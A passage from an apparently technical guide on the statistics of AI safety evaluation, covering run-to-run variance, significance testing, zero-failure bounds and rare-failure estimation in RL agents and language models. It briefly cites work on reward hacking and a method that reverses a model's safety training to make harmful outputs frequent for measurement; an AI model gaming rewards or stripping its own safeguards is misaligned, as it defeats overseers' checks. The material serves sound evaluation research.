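Because of underspecification, the spread between training runs can be smaller in reward than in safety scores. Training pushes every agent towards high reward on ordinary levels, so successful agents get similar scores there, but it puts little or no such pressure on what they do on distinguishing levels. The yellow-line agents all learned to reach a yellow line quickly, but differed widely when they had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem. A researcher therefore has to measure the spread on the safety test itself, because a small spread in reward doesn't show that three runs are enough for a safety score.

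A small number of training runs can hide how much the resulting agents differ. If half of all runs produce agents that choose the line and half produce agents that choose the gem, three runs will all agree in a quarter of experiments, and five will all agree in about 6%. The researcher would then wrongly report that the training method produces a consistent preference.

### If only one agent will be used

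One good objection is that a company deploys a particular agent, so the other agents it might have trained don't affect its customers. If another seed would have produced a car with a catastrophe rate of 60%, passengers in the deployed car are unaffected. For a claim about one agent, the run term drops out of the variance formula, and it makes sense to test that agent on many levels.

The owner of a self-driving car cares how much that one car's behaviour varies. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) distinguishes this from the variation between training runs. In its example, one robot cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of days and burns the eggs on the other 15%. A second robot, which makes a decent breakfast every day, has the same average score, but most people would probably prefer it. The paper proposes scoring a policy by its average return minus α times its spread, where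 the user chooses α.

However, their preferred measure of spread, the median absolute deviation, is unsuitable for rare accidents. It is the median distance of the results from their own median, and they chose it because outliers barely affect it. If the first robot's breakfasts were all either superb or burnt, more than half of the results would equal the median and the spread would be zero. The two robots would then get the same score whatever the value of α, even though a plain failure rate would show the burnt eggs.

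Companies often deploy the agent that tested best out of several, and its result is partly luck. In MetaDrive's dense traffic, the ten agents trained with the CLIP bonus had an average catastrophe rate of 19.4%, and the best of them had 6%. Chance in a test of 50 scenarios could account for about a third of the variance between these ten rates. Moving the best agent's rate a third of the way back towards the average gives about 11%, a more realistic forecast for new scenarios of the same kind. A fresh test of the chosen agent would make this rough correction unnecessary. The test should also measure how far the car drives, because in more than a quarter of these agents' episodes the car incurred no cost but earned almost no reward. Most of those episodes came from two of the ten agents.

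A test result for one agent also may no longer hold after the company retrains it, for instance to add a feature. Repeating a training method can produce an agent that is more or less safe than the last one, and without knowing how much results vary between training runs, nobody can tell how well the old result predicts the new agent's safety. The same applies to people who read about a safe training method and use it to train their own agents.

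Even if an agent never changes, other training runs can help predict what it will do in situations nobody has tested. Suppose a company has one agent trained to reach yellow lines and wants to know whether the agent would go to a green line or a yellow gem. Before anyone runs that test, the best forecast is the share of retrained agents that choose the line. If they all make the same choice, the company can be fairly confident that its own agent will too, but if they split, the company needs to test its agent in that situation.

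## Testing whether a safety method beats its baseline

To show that a training method makes agents safer, a researcher has to compare it with a baseline, usually an existing method. Suppose mice trained with the old method step on the trap in 10% of mazes, and mice trained with the new one do so in 5%. The failure rate seems to have halved, but the researcher might have got a different result with other mazes or after training the mice again.

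The usual check is to calculate how often chance would produce a difference at least this large if the methods were equally safe. This probability is the p-value, and by convention a difference is statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%. One in twenty comparisons between equally safe methods will therefore count as significant.

### Improvements that may be noise

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes an experiment in which researchers trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the training seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.0016. In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer compared two algorithms that perform equally well on the same task, using five runs of each, and got a p-value of 0.031.

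*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) measured how using few training runs affects results on Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives agents two to three hours of play at each of 26 games. Earlier papers had mostly used three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see what a smaller study might have reported. They found that the published scores were unreliable. For example, an algorithm called DER had a lower published score than one called OTR, but may be the better algorithm. Even when they compared two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm, the median score across games could differ by 20%.

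They also re-examined published claims on Procgen, using ten runs per game. For each claim that algorithm X improves on algorithm Y, they computed the probability of improvement,

P(X > Y) = (1/T) × Σ P(X_t > Y_t),

where T is the number of games and P(X_t > Y_t) is the chance that a random run of X beats a random run of Y on game t. A value of 50% means that neither has an advantage. Several claimed improvements had a probability of only 50 to 70%, and one, of UCB-DrAC over PLR, had a probability of 40 to 50%.

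A probability of improvement of 60% means that a random run of the new method beats a random run of the baseline 60% of the time, not that there is a 60% chance that the new method is better on average. If two methods have average failure rates of 5% and 10%, and each rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the safer method wins only about 76% of pairings. The measure also ignores the size of each win or loss. A method that is slightly safer in nine runs out of ten and disastrous in the tenth would score about 90%, so a safety paper should report both the probability of improvement and the difference in failure rates.

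*Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the vast majority of published results on safe-learning benchmarks were single numbers with no measure of uncertainty. Newer studies sometimes rerun their comparisons with more seeds. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) first compared five methods with three seeds each, then added six more seeds in each of four environments. Even with nine seeds, some of the proposed method's advantages were not statistically significant, though its average was never below a baseline's from the second round of human feedback onward. The nine-seed averages still include any luck in the original three seeds, so the six new seeds alone would be a cleaner test.

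An earlier draft of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reported that training to repair an agent's weakness had succeeded 0 times out of 14, and concluded that such training could not work. Running the same training with five seeds overturned that conclusion, as the success rate ranged from 0 to 86%. The paper estimates that, with a standard deviation between runs of about 30 points, a single-run comparison makes a real improvement of 7.7 points look like a deterioration 33 to 44% of the time.

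### Testing both agents on the same levels

A researcher can remove some of the noise by testing both agents on the same levels, which is called paired testing. Let x_m and y_m be the results of the old and new agents on level m, and d_m = x_m − y_m the difference. The estimated improvement is the average of these differences, and its standard error is s_d/√M, where s_d is their standard deviation and M is the number of levels. The variance of the difference is

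Var(d) = Var(x) + Var(y) − 2 Cov(x, y).

If the trap is in a maze's only corridor, it tends to catch both mice. This raises both x_m and y_m, so their difference stays about the same and the maze's difficulty adds little noise to the comparison.

The number of levels needed depends on the power of the test, which is the chance that it finds a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the approximate number is

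n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/Δ²,

where Δ is the true difference and V is the variance of the difference between one result from each side. If two fixed agents fail in 10% and 5% of levels and each plays its own random levels, V is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.1375, and each agent needs about 430 levels. If they play the same levels and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, V falls to 0.072 and about 225 shared levels are enough.

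With yes-or-no outcomes, only the levels where the agents differ help decide which is safer. In a typical set of 225 mazes, both mice would fail in eight or nine, only the old mouse in 14, and only the new mouse in three. If the mice were equally safe, each of the 17 mazes where they differ would be equally likely to favor either mouse, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time.

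The saving from pairing depends on how strongly the two mice's results correlate, which researchers have to measure. If the new mouse avoids the old mouse's mistakes but makes others in different mazes, the correlation may be close to zero, and pairing then saves almost nothing. Testing on too few levels can also change a ranking. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about training language models by reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) mentions a test whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500.

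Pairing does not remove the spread between training runs. In the earlier variance formula, both methods share the level effect l_m, so it cancels in the subtraction. But each run has its own effect r_k, and the difference between the two run effects is the same on every level. If the new method happened to produce an unusually careful mouse, that mouse will look good in all 225 mazes, and testing it in a thousand more will not remove this advantage.

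A paired test on many levels can therefore give a tiny p-value even when there is little evidence that one method is better. With a standard deviation between runs of 5 points, two mice trained with the same method typically differ by about 7 points. If they were tested on 1,000 shared mazes with a correlation of 0.5, the test would find a significant difference about four times out of five. The difference between those two mice would be real, but a researcher who had labelled them as different methods would have reported an improvement that doesn't exist.

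Using the same training seed for both methods rarely helps, because the methods soon give the agents different experiences. Training both on the same levels helps more, because it removes the spread that comes from some training sets being harder than others.

### How many training runs a comparison needs

The same formula gives the number of training runs needed. If each run is tested on unlimited levels, its failure rate is known exactly, and the only variation left is the spread between runs. If that spread is 0.05 for both methods, V is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, and telling a 10% failure rate from a 5% one takes about 16 runs per method. A difference of 3 points takes 44 runs per method, and a difference of 2 points takes 99.

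The table shows the statistical power of smaller experiments. It assumes that results across runs follow a bell curve and that the researcher estimates the spread from those same runs and uses a t-test.

| Training runs per method | Chance of a significant result | Chance that the safer method looks more dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No test possible | 24% |
| 3 | 16% | 11% |
| 5 | 29% | 6% |
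| 10 | 56% | 1% |
| 16 | 78% | 0.2% |

With three runs per method, the researcher would miss a real drop in the failure rate from 10% to 5% about five times out of six. Significant results would usually exaggerate the improvement because, if the estimated spread is about right, a difference has to be at least 11 percentage points to reach significance, more than twice the true difference.

With three runs per method, a permutation test, which does not assume a bell curve, cannot produce a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold. The test considers every way of dividing the results between the two methods, and the p-value is the share of divisions that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so, as Tetteh and Fleming point out, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20. This applies only if the researcher predicted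 in advance which method would be safer. Otherwise, the minimum is 1/10, even if all three new agents beat all three old ones. With five runs per method and no predicted direction, the minimum falls to 2/252, or about 0.8%.

The spread can also be much larger than 5 points. It was 13 points, including test noise, for Tetteh and Fleming's ten ordinary Lagrangian agents in dense traffic. If another method varied as much, detecting a 5-point difference with 80% power would take about 106 runs per method, and detecting even the 12.2-point reduction they measured would take about 18.

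Testing on fewer levels raises the number of runs needed. With the variances from the example with five mice, testing every agent once on the same 100 levels would raise it from 16 to about 20. With 1,000 levels, it would stay at about 16. It therefore makes sense to test on many generated levels and spend the rest of the budget on training.

### Side-effect penalties in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, compared methods for reducing side effects in SafeLife, the game in which agents build or remove patterns and may destroy green ones along the way. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a second, randomly generated goal and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue that goal. With one such goal, the reward for action a in state s becomes

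R(s, a) − λ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing)|,

where R is the ordinary reward, Q is the estimated future reward for the random goal, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Destroying a pattern usually changes what the agent could achieve later, while a step that it can easily undo changes little. The baseline was PPO without any penalty.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO | AUP's side effects compared with PPO |
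| --- | --- | --- |
| Building, easy levels | Higher | 28% |
| Removing, easy levels | About equal | About 75% |
| Building, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Building, with random growth | 111% | 39% |

For each task, Turner and colleagues generated four sets of eight levels. For each method, they trained five agents on each of three sets and three agents on the fourth, for a total of 18 training runs, far more than the single run per penalty in Wainwright and Eckersley's original SafeLife experiments. However, Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels rather than on SafeLife's 100 fixed test levels for each type. The percentages therefore describe performance on 32 training levels per task and may partly reflect memorised routes.

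The 18 runs are not fully independent, because agents trained on the same eight levels are all affected by how easy or difficult those levels are. Turner and colleagues note that AUP's performance seems sensitive to the set of levels. The effective number of runs for a claim about new levels is therefore between 4 and 18.

The bands in their graphs extend one standard deviation to either side of the average and are not confidence intervals. If the 18 runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the average would extend only about 0.5 standard deviations to either side. If the results depended entirely on the level set, the effective sample size would be 4 and the interval would extend about 1.6 standard deviations. Readers therefore can't judge significance from whether the bands overlap.

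Every method trained on the same level sets, so a better analysis would compare the methods within each set. A researcher could average each method's runs within a set, subtract AUP's average from PPO's, and test the four differences. Even if all four favoured AUP, a test that counted only their direction would give a p-value of 2/16, or 12.5%. A t-test could reach significance, but only if the average difference were more than about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the four differences. The reductions to 28% and 39% might pass, but the smaller reduction in the removal task is less likely to. The paper plots the individual runs but doesn't print their values, so readers can't tell from the graphs alone which reductions would pass.

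A second experiment on the easy building task also found fewer side effects with AUP than with PPO, but the reduction was smaller. With default settings, AUP agents caused just over half as many side effects as PPO agents, compared with 28% as many in the main comparison on that task. The second experiment also included agents that played a new level in every episode, so they could not have memorised the levels. Side effects tended to rise with the number of training levels, but even the worst version of AUP caused fewer than PPO for every number of levels, including unlimited ones, so picking a lucky version can't explain the result. This is the best evidence in the paper that AUP reduces side effects on new levels, although it covers only the easiest building task, which Turner and colleagues also used to tune their settings.

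The 100 test levels would have been enough to compare individual agents. With the spreads that Wainwright and Eckersley report for building tasks, a comparison on 100 levels has 80% power to detect a drop in the side-effect score from 0.35 to about 0.26, or to about 0.29 if results on shared levels have a correlation of 0.5. A reduction to 63% of the baseline or less would therefore have shown up clearly. A claim about AUP as a method is limited by the number of training runs and training sets rather than the number of test levels.

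### Agents that are safer because they do less

An agent that stays still rarely causes side effects. In Wainwright and Eckersley's removal task with randomly growing patterns, raising the penalty from 0 to 1.5 lowered the side-effect score for green patterns from 0.28 to 0.01, but it also lowered the share of the task completed from 76% to 1%. On a navigation task, even a small penalty cut the share of levels that agents completed from 64% to 7% without reducing side effects.

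One solution is to combine everything into a single score. Weights & Biases' *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments* uses

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects,

where reward and side effects are shares between 0 and 1 and length is the number of steps. An agent that does nothing scores about zero. By this formula, all five agents in Wainwright and Eckersley's static building task score below zero, so doing nothing would have been better. In the static removal task, a penalty of 1 raises the score from about 26 to 36. But that ranking depends on the weight of 200. With a weight below about 80, the agent without a penalty would win, and nothing in the experiment determines the right weight.

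Reporting both reward and safety makes the trade-off between them visible. In the robot tasks in *SB-TRPO* (2025), methods with a higher probability of safety than the proposed one generally earned much less reward. The paper reports that its own method has either the highest reward among methods that are safe at least half the time, or the highest safety among methods with positive reward. Both rankings are reasonable, but a method that needs to lead only one of them has two chances to win. A stricter test would set a limit on lost reward before the experiment, then require the method to be safer than its baseline and stay within that limit.

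In Tetteh and Fleming's dense traffic, cars hardly drove in 28.6% of episodes with the modified method, compared with 5.2% with the baseline. This difference may also explain part of the modified method's lower catastrophe rate.

### Unequal tuning

Every learning algorithm has settings that researchers choose by trial and error, such as how far one update may change the policy. If they tune their own method but run the baseline with default settings, part of the measured improvement comes from the tuning. Tomilin and colleagues found that changing one such setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three safe-learning methods on the Point Push task from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of a rival method, FOCOPS. Safety costs stayed close to the limit for most settings, so in their benchmark unequal tuning would distort reward more than safety.

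Sometimes a baseline barely works until somebody tunes it. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that several baselines were difficult to train in generated traffic with a standard software library's default settings. They became more stable with a tighter limit on how much one update could change the policy. Beating those baselines at their default settings would have been weak evidence for a new method.

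The choice of baseline can even reverse a result. On a simulated racetrack, Tetteh and Fleming's method had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%. The ordinary Lagrangian method had a rate of 18.3% with one group of settings, but 2.5% with settings that matched those of the new method. Tetteh and Fleming treat the comparison as uninformative about safety because the matched baseline had only two training runs and none of the cars got far on this track.

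*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends that reports list the settings tried for each algorithm. It also warns that beating an algorithm that ignores safety is no surprise, and recommends comparing a new safe-learning method with other safe-learning methods and simple rule-based controllers. Researchers should give every method in the comparison the same tuning budget and choose settings by the same rule, based on both reward and cost.

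### Many comparisons and lucky checkpoints

Comparing several methods on several tasks will probably produce some significant differences by chance. With 20 independent comparisons of equally safe methods at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Colas and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, the threshold drops to 0.25%, and the earlier example needs about 30 training runs instead of 16.

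Ranking many methods is even harder than comparing one with a baseline. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple environments, then used the results to simulate smaller studies. They found that identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs per algorithm in each environment, unless one algorithm was clearly ahead in all of them.

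Selective reporting has the same effect as running many tests. Tetteh and Fleming tested their method in three traffic settings. The catastrophe rate fell by 12.2 percentage points in the hardest, barely changed in the middle one, and rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest. If they had reported only the hardest setting, the method would have looked clearly successful. Researchers can avoid this by naming one main comparison before the experiment and reporting all the others. Correcting for multiple tests makes false claims of improvement less likely, but it also makes real harm easier to miss. An apparent increase in danger, such as the one in easy traffic, is worth checking with new training runs even if it fails the corrected threshold.

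Choosing the best agent by its results on the test levels is another hidden form of multiple comparison. Researchers usually save the network at many points during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. If 20 checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 10% and each plays its own 100 random levels, the lowest measured failure rate will be about 5% on average. Compared with a baseline's final checkpoint at 10%, this looks like the improvement from the start of this section, although the true failure rates are the same. Testing every checkpoint on the same levels makes the effect smaller but does not remove it.

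Agarwal and colleagues found that the published scores for an algorithm called CURL came from a procedure that involved taking a maximum over several evaluations. When they evaluated the older algorithm DER in the same way, it scored far above the published CURL results. Because picking the highest score can inflate results, *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to invent learning algorithms, reports fresh tests of its winners. On seven of nine tasks, the winners scored lower in these tests than they had during selection.

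Choosing checkpoints on a separate set of validation levels avoids this. The SafeLife benchmark from Weights & Biases has five fixed validation levels besides its 100 test levels, but five are too few to choose a safe agent reliably. With the standard deviation of 0.23 from Wainwright and Eckersley's building task, the average side-effect score over five levels has a standard error of about 0.10, so the choice would depend largely on luck. A generator could easily supply several hundred validation levels.

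### When "no significant difference" does not mean "equally safe"

A non-significant result often means only that the experiment was small. With five runs per method, a researcher would miss a real doubling of the failure rate, from 5% to 10%, in 71% of experiments. If the researcher then reports that the new method is "as safe as" the old one, readers won't learn that it fails twice as often.

Tetteh and Fleming report two differences in catastrophe rate that are not significant, but only the second is evidence that the methods have similar rates. In medium traffic, the baseline rate was 26% and the interval for the change ran from −8.8 to +14.0 points, so the new method could be a good deal safer or much more dangerous. In a simulator where a car has to reach a goal among hazards, the baseline rate was 13.2% and the interval ran from −3.1 to +1.9 points. With six runs per method, even that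 interval may understate the uncertainty.

To show that a new method is not less safe, a researcher has to decide beforehand how large an increase in the failure rate would be acceptable. The whole confidence interval for the increase must then lie below that limit. If the methods are equally safe and their runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the researcher needs about 16 runs per method for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point increase, and about 99 for the same chance of ruling out a 2-point increase.

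## What a test with no observed failures shows

A mouse that never touches the trap in 100 held-out mazes has a measured failure rate of 0%. But a mouse that fails in 1% of all mazes would also get through 100 random ones without failing about 37% of the time. A test with no observed failures can therefore only put an upper limit on the failure rate, not show that the agent never fails. That limit depends on the number of independent trials.

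### The upper bound after zero failures

If every trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance has dropped to 5%, since an agent with any higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is about 3/n.

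| Trials without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 256 | 1.16% | 1.17% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

An agent whose true failure rate equals the bound has a 95% chance of failing at least once in the next n trials. So an agent that gets through 3,000 mazes without a failure could still have a 95% chance of failing at least once in the next 3,000.

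Published safety results often report zero failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's model o4-mini in 2,800 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could be as high as 0.11%. The paper's own example is a language model that sometimes writes insecure code for comparing passwords or other secrets, which the researchers compared with a version trained further on secure code. Two thousand attempts per model typically produced no failure from either, which limits both rates to 0.15% but does not show whether the extra training helped. Distinguishing the two models' failure rates took a few hundred thousand attempts.

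### Clean episodes on the same levels

The bound assumes independent trials. Suppose the mouse plays 100 mazes 30 times each and never fails. Putting n = 3,000 into the formula gives 0.1%. But if the mouse always fails in some mazes and never in others, 29 of the 30 episodes in each maze add no information. The test then counts as only 100 independent trials, so the share of mazes in which the mouse always fails could still be as high as about 3%.

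Real agents usually lie between these extremes. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 15.5, so the 3,000 episodes count as about 194 independent ones and the bound is about 1.5%. That figure fits a generator that makes a few bad mazes in which the mouse fails about half the time. The beta-binomial model, which spreads the failure probabilities more smoothly, gives 0.75% for the same correlation. A test with no failures cannot show which bound is right, or even whether the correlation is 0.5, because its results have no variance to divide between levels and episodes. The researcher has to estimate the correlation from other data, such as earlier tests of a weaker agent, or assume the worst-case bound of 3%. With a level generator, it is easier to run the agent once in each of 3,000 different mazes, which gives a bound of 0.1% whatever the correlation.

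The same formula applies to training runs. If a researcher trains five agents and none is unsafe, n is 5 and the upper bound on the share of unsafe agents the method produces is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%, however many levels each agent has played. With no unsafe agents, the bound falls to 26% after 10 runs, 14% after 20 and 5% after 59.

### Intervals for few or no failures

When a test finds no failures, the usual normal-approximation confidence interval runs from 0% to 0%, because its standard error is calculated from the measured failure rate, which is zero.

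Three common alternatives do not shrink to zero width when a test has no failures. Wilson's interval contains every failure rate within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, with the standard error calculated from each candidate rate instead of the measured rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and excludes a rate only if it would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, less than 2.5% of the time. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, here that all failure rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely, and updates it with the results. After k failures in n trials, this gives a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%.

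| 95% interval | 0 failures in 100 mazes | 1 failure in 100 mazes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.95% to 2.95% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.70% | 0.18% to 5.45% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 3.62% | 0.03% to 5.45% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.03% to 3.59% | 0.24% to 5.39% |

The upper ends in the middle column are higher than the formula's 2.95% because two-sided intervals allow a 2.5% error on each side. The formula puts the whole 5% on one side, which makes sense when the only concern is that the agent might be more dangerous than it looks. The Bayesian interval excludes a failure rate of zero even though the mouse never failed.

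Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true value. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation.) They simulated 80,000 test sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, with true success rates drawn evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also contained it too rarely, while Wilson's and the Bayesian interval did well. When the questions came in clusters, the intervals were too narrow even after the standard correction, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters worked at every size.

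The normal 95% interval contains the true rate 92.5% of the time on average, but that average is over all success rates, most of which are far from 0 or 100%. Safety tests measure failure rates near zero, where the interval contains the true rate much less often. If a mouse fails in 1% of mazes and plays 100, the interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time, mostly because 37% of such tests have no failures.

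Researchers disagree about which interval should replace it. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's or the Bayesian one because Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider than necessary. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, reject Wilson's because it contains the true failure rate 95% of the time only on average over all possible rates. They recommend Clopper-Pearson, which is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Wilson's can fall well below 95% when failures are rare. If the true rate is 0.17%, Wilson's interval contains it in only 84% of tests with 100 mazes, because a single failure puts the whole interval above it. This error makes the agent look too dangerous, and the upper ends of the two intervals are almost the same, so for a claim that failures are rarer than some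 limit, the choice between them matters little, although only Clopper-Pearson has the guarantee.

### Searching for failures

Random testing is slow when failures are rare. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues showed how much time testers can save by searching for failures with the failure-predicting network described earlier. For the driving agents, their program drew 1,000 random tracks, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of a crash, and repeated this until the car hit a wall. For the simulated humanoids, it chose among 10,000 starting poses.

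| | Random testing | Search | Typical saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes | 3,100 times |

These are medians over five agents, so the savings do not exactly equal the ratios of the two columns. Random testing took 77 hours to find one fall, while the search took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training the network. The humanoid agents had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, and even a random test with as many episodes would have had more than a 5% chance of finding no falls.

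Random testing was also a poor way to choose between agents. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent, 36 had never failed by the end of random testing, so those 36 could not be ranked. Using estimates guided by the network, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one they picked using random testing.

A search that finds a failure proves that the agent can fail, but not how often it does. Finding no failures proves even less, because the zero-failure bound holds only for randomly drawn levels. The search also relies on the finished agent failing in much the same ways as its earlier versions. A simpler search, which replays the starting positions that caused failures in training, relies on this too. It found no failures for one humanoid agent, because the agent had learned to handle those positions but still fell from others.

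### Importance sampling

The weighting described earlier, which turns results from deliberately chosen levels into a failure rate, is called importance sampling. If the levels come from a new distribution q instead of the generator's distribution p, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ c_t × p(x_t)/q(x_t),

where x_t is the t-th level and c_t is 1 if the agent failed on it and 0 if not. A kind of level that the test includes ten times too often gets a weight of one tenth.

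Suppose dangerous mazes make up 0.1% of the generator's output, and a researcher tests 1,000 mazes, about half of them dangerous. Each dangerous maze has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each ordinary one has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If the mouse fails in 100 dangerous mazes and no ordinary ones, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.02%. The standard error is about 0.002 percentage points, and random testing would need about 555,000 mazes to get the same standard error.

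This precision depends on the mouse never failing in ordinary mazes, and the test included only about 500 of them. By the zero-failure bound, the mouse could still fail in 0.6% of ordinary mazes, which would make the overall failure rate about 30 times the estimate. A single failure in an ordinary maze would have added 0.2 percentage points, ten times the whole estimate. The standard error doesn't reflect this uncertainty because it is calculated only from observed failures. Importance sampling works well when the researcher knows where nearly all the failures are, but otherwise it tends to give an estimate that is too low, with a small standard error. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests and using the result from those if they produce at least several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

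For language models, Reichherzer and colleagues get the new distribution by undoing safety training. They compare the probabilities the model assigns to each next word before and after the training, then shift them in the opposite direction until failures become common. They estimate the original failure rate in two ways, by reweighting the failures and by extrapolating the trend. In 37 of 41 cases, their method came within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, using up to about 1,000 labelled attempts for failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. Reweighting was more accurate than extrapolation for short pieces of code that can go wrong in only one way. For longer code, the altered model did not always reproduce every type of mistake, and the reweighted estimates were sometimes far off. The method also requires full access to the word probabilities of both versions of the model,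 which outside testers of a commercial model seldom have.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and repeatedly shift the sampling budget to half-finished answers that look likely to end in a failure. They identify these answers from the model's internal activity, so the gain depends on how well that activity predicts the failure.

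### Extrapolating from the riskiest cases

The methods above need observed failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability of failure instead, because a model may refuse a request every time in a test and still have a small chance of answering it. The researchers sent language models many different requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of their experiments, they computed the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model, without waiting for the model to produce it.

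They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. Let p_n be the probability that only one request in n exceeds, and let ψ_n = −log(−log p_n). For many distributions, extreme value theory predicts that far enough out in the tail

log(1/n) = aψ_n + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extend the line to larger n. Along this line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of p_n by the same factor. For example, if the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻³ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻², the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase. The forecast is about 5% for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

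Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 requests were tested against results from 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the ψ values, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety claim, but finding no failures in 1,000 requests does not by itself give a forecast.

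The forecast assumes that the ten riskiest requests already belong to the tail that matters. If one level in 50,000 contains a danger absent from the tested levels, the line fitted to those levels does not predict it. Jones and colleagues also drew test and deployment requests from the same distribution, and did not test what happens when users change their behaviour. The method takes more computation for an agent in a maze, because a researcher cannot read the chance of stepping on a trap 40 moves later directly from the network and would have to run the agent through each maze hundreds of times. Mazes with no observed failures would still give no value of ψ to fit.

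### Sampling until the estimate is precise enough

Statistical model checking, a technique from software verification, runs a simulated system many times at random and estimates a probability with a guaranteed precision. The tester can set the precision in advance, and the program then keeps running simulations until it reaches that precision. *PyDSMC*, by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, presents a tool that does this for trained agents in most standard simulators. The tool's default target is a relative error of 5% at 95% confidence.

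That default suits common failures. By the normal approximation, it takes about 14,000 episodes at a failure rate of 10%, but 1.5 million at 0.1%. For an agent that never fails, a relative error has no meaning, because 5% of zero is zero. A program that uses normal intervals could even stop straight away, since an interval of zero width satisfies any requirement. An absolute error avoids this problem. Okamoto's inequality guarantees an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, whatever the failure rate, if the number of episodes is at least

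ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

About 1.8 million episodes are enough to estimate any failure rate to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% at the same confidence takes only 3,000 episodes if none of them fails. The difference is so large because most of the extra episodes add precision at failure rates that a safety test would reject anyway.

Budde and colleagues warn that computing an interval after every episode and stopping once it is narrow enough breaks the interval's guarantee, even with Clopper-Pearson intervals, because the width depends on the results. A lucky run with few failures produces a narrow interval, so the test tends to stop while the agent looks safer than it is. Suppose a mouse fails in 10% of mazes and the researcher stops when the interval is at most 10 points wide. The interval then lies entirely below the true rate in 3.6% of tests,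 instead of at most 2.5%. A sound alternative is to use part of the allowed error for a rough estimate, calculate from that estimate how many more episodes are needed, and then run all of them.

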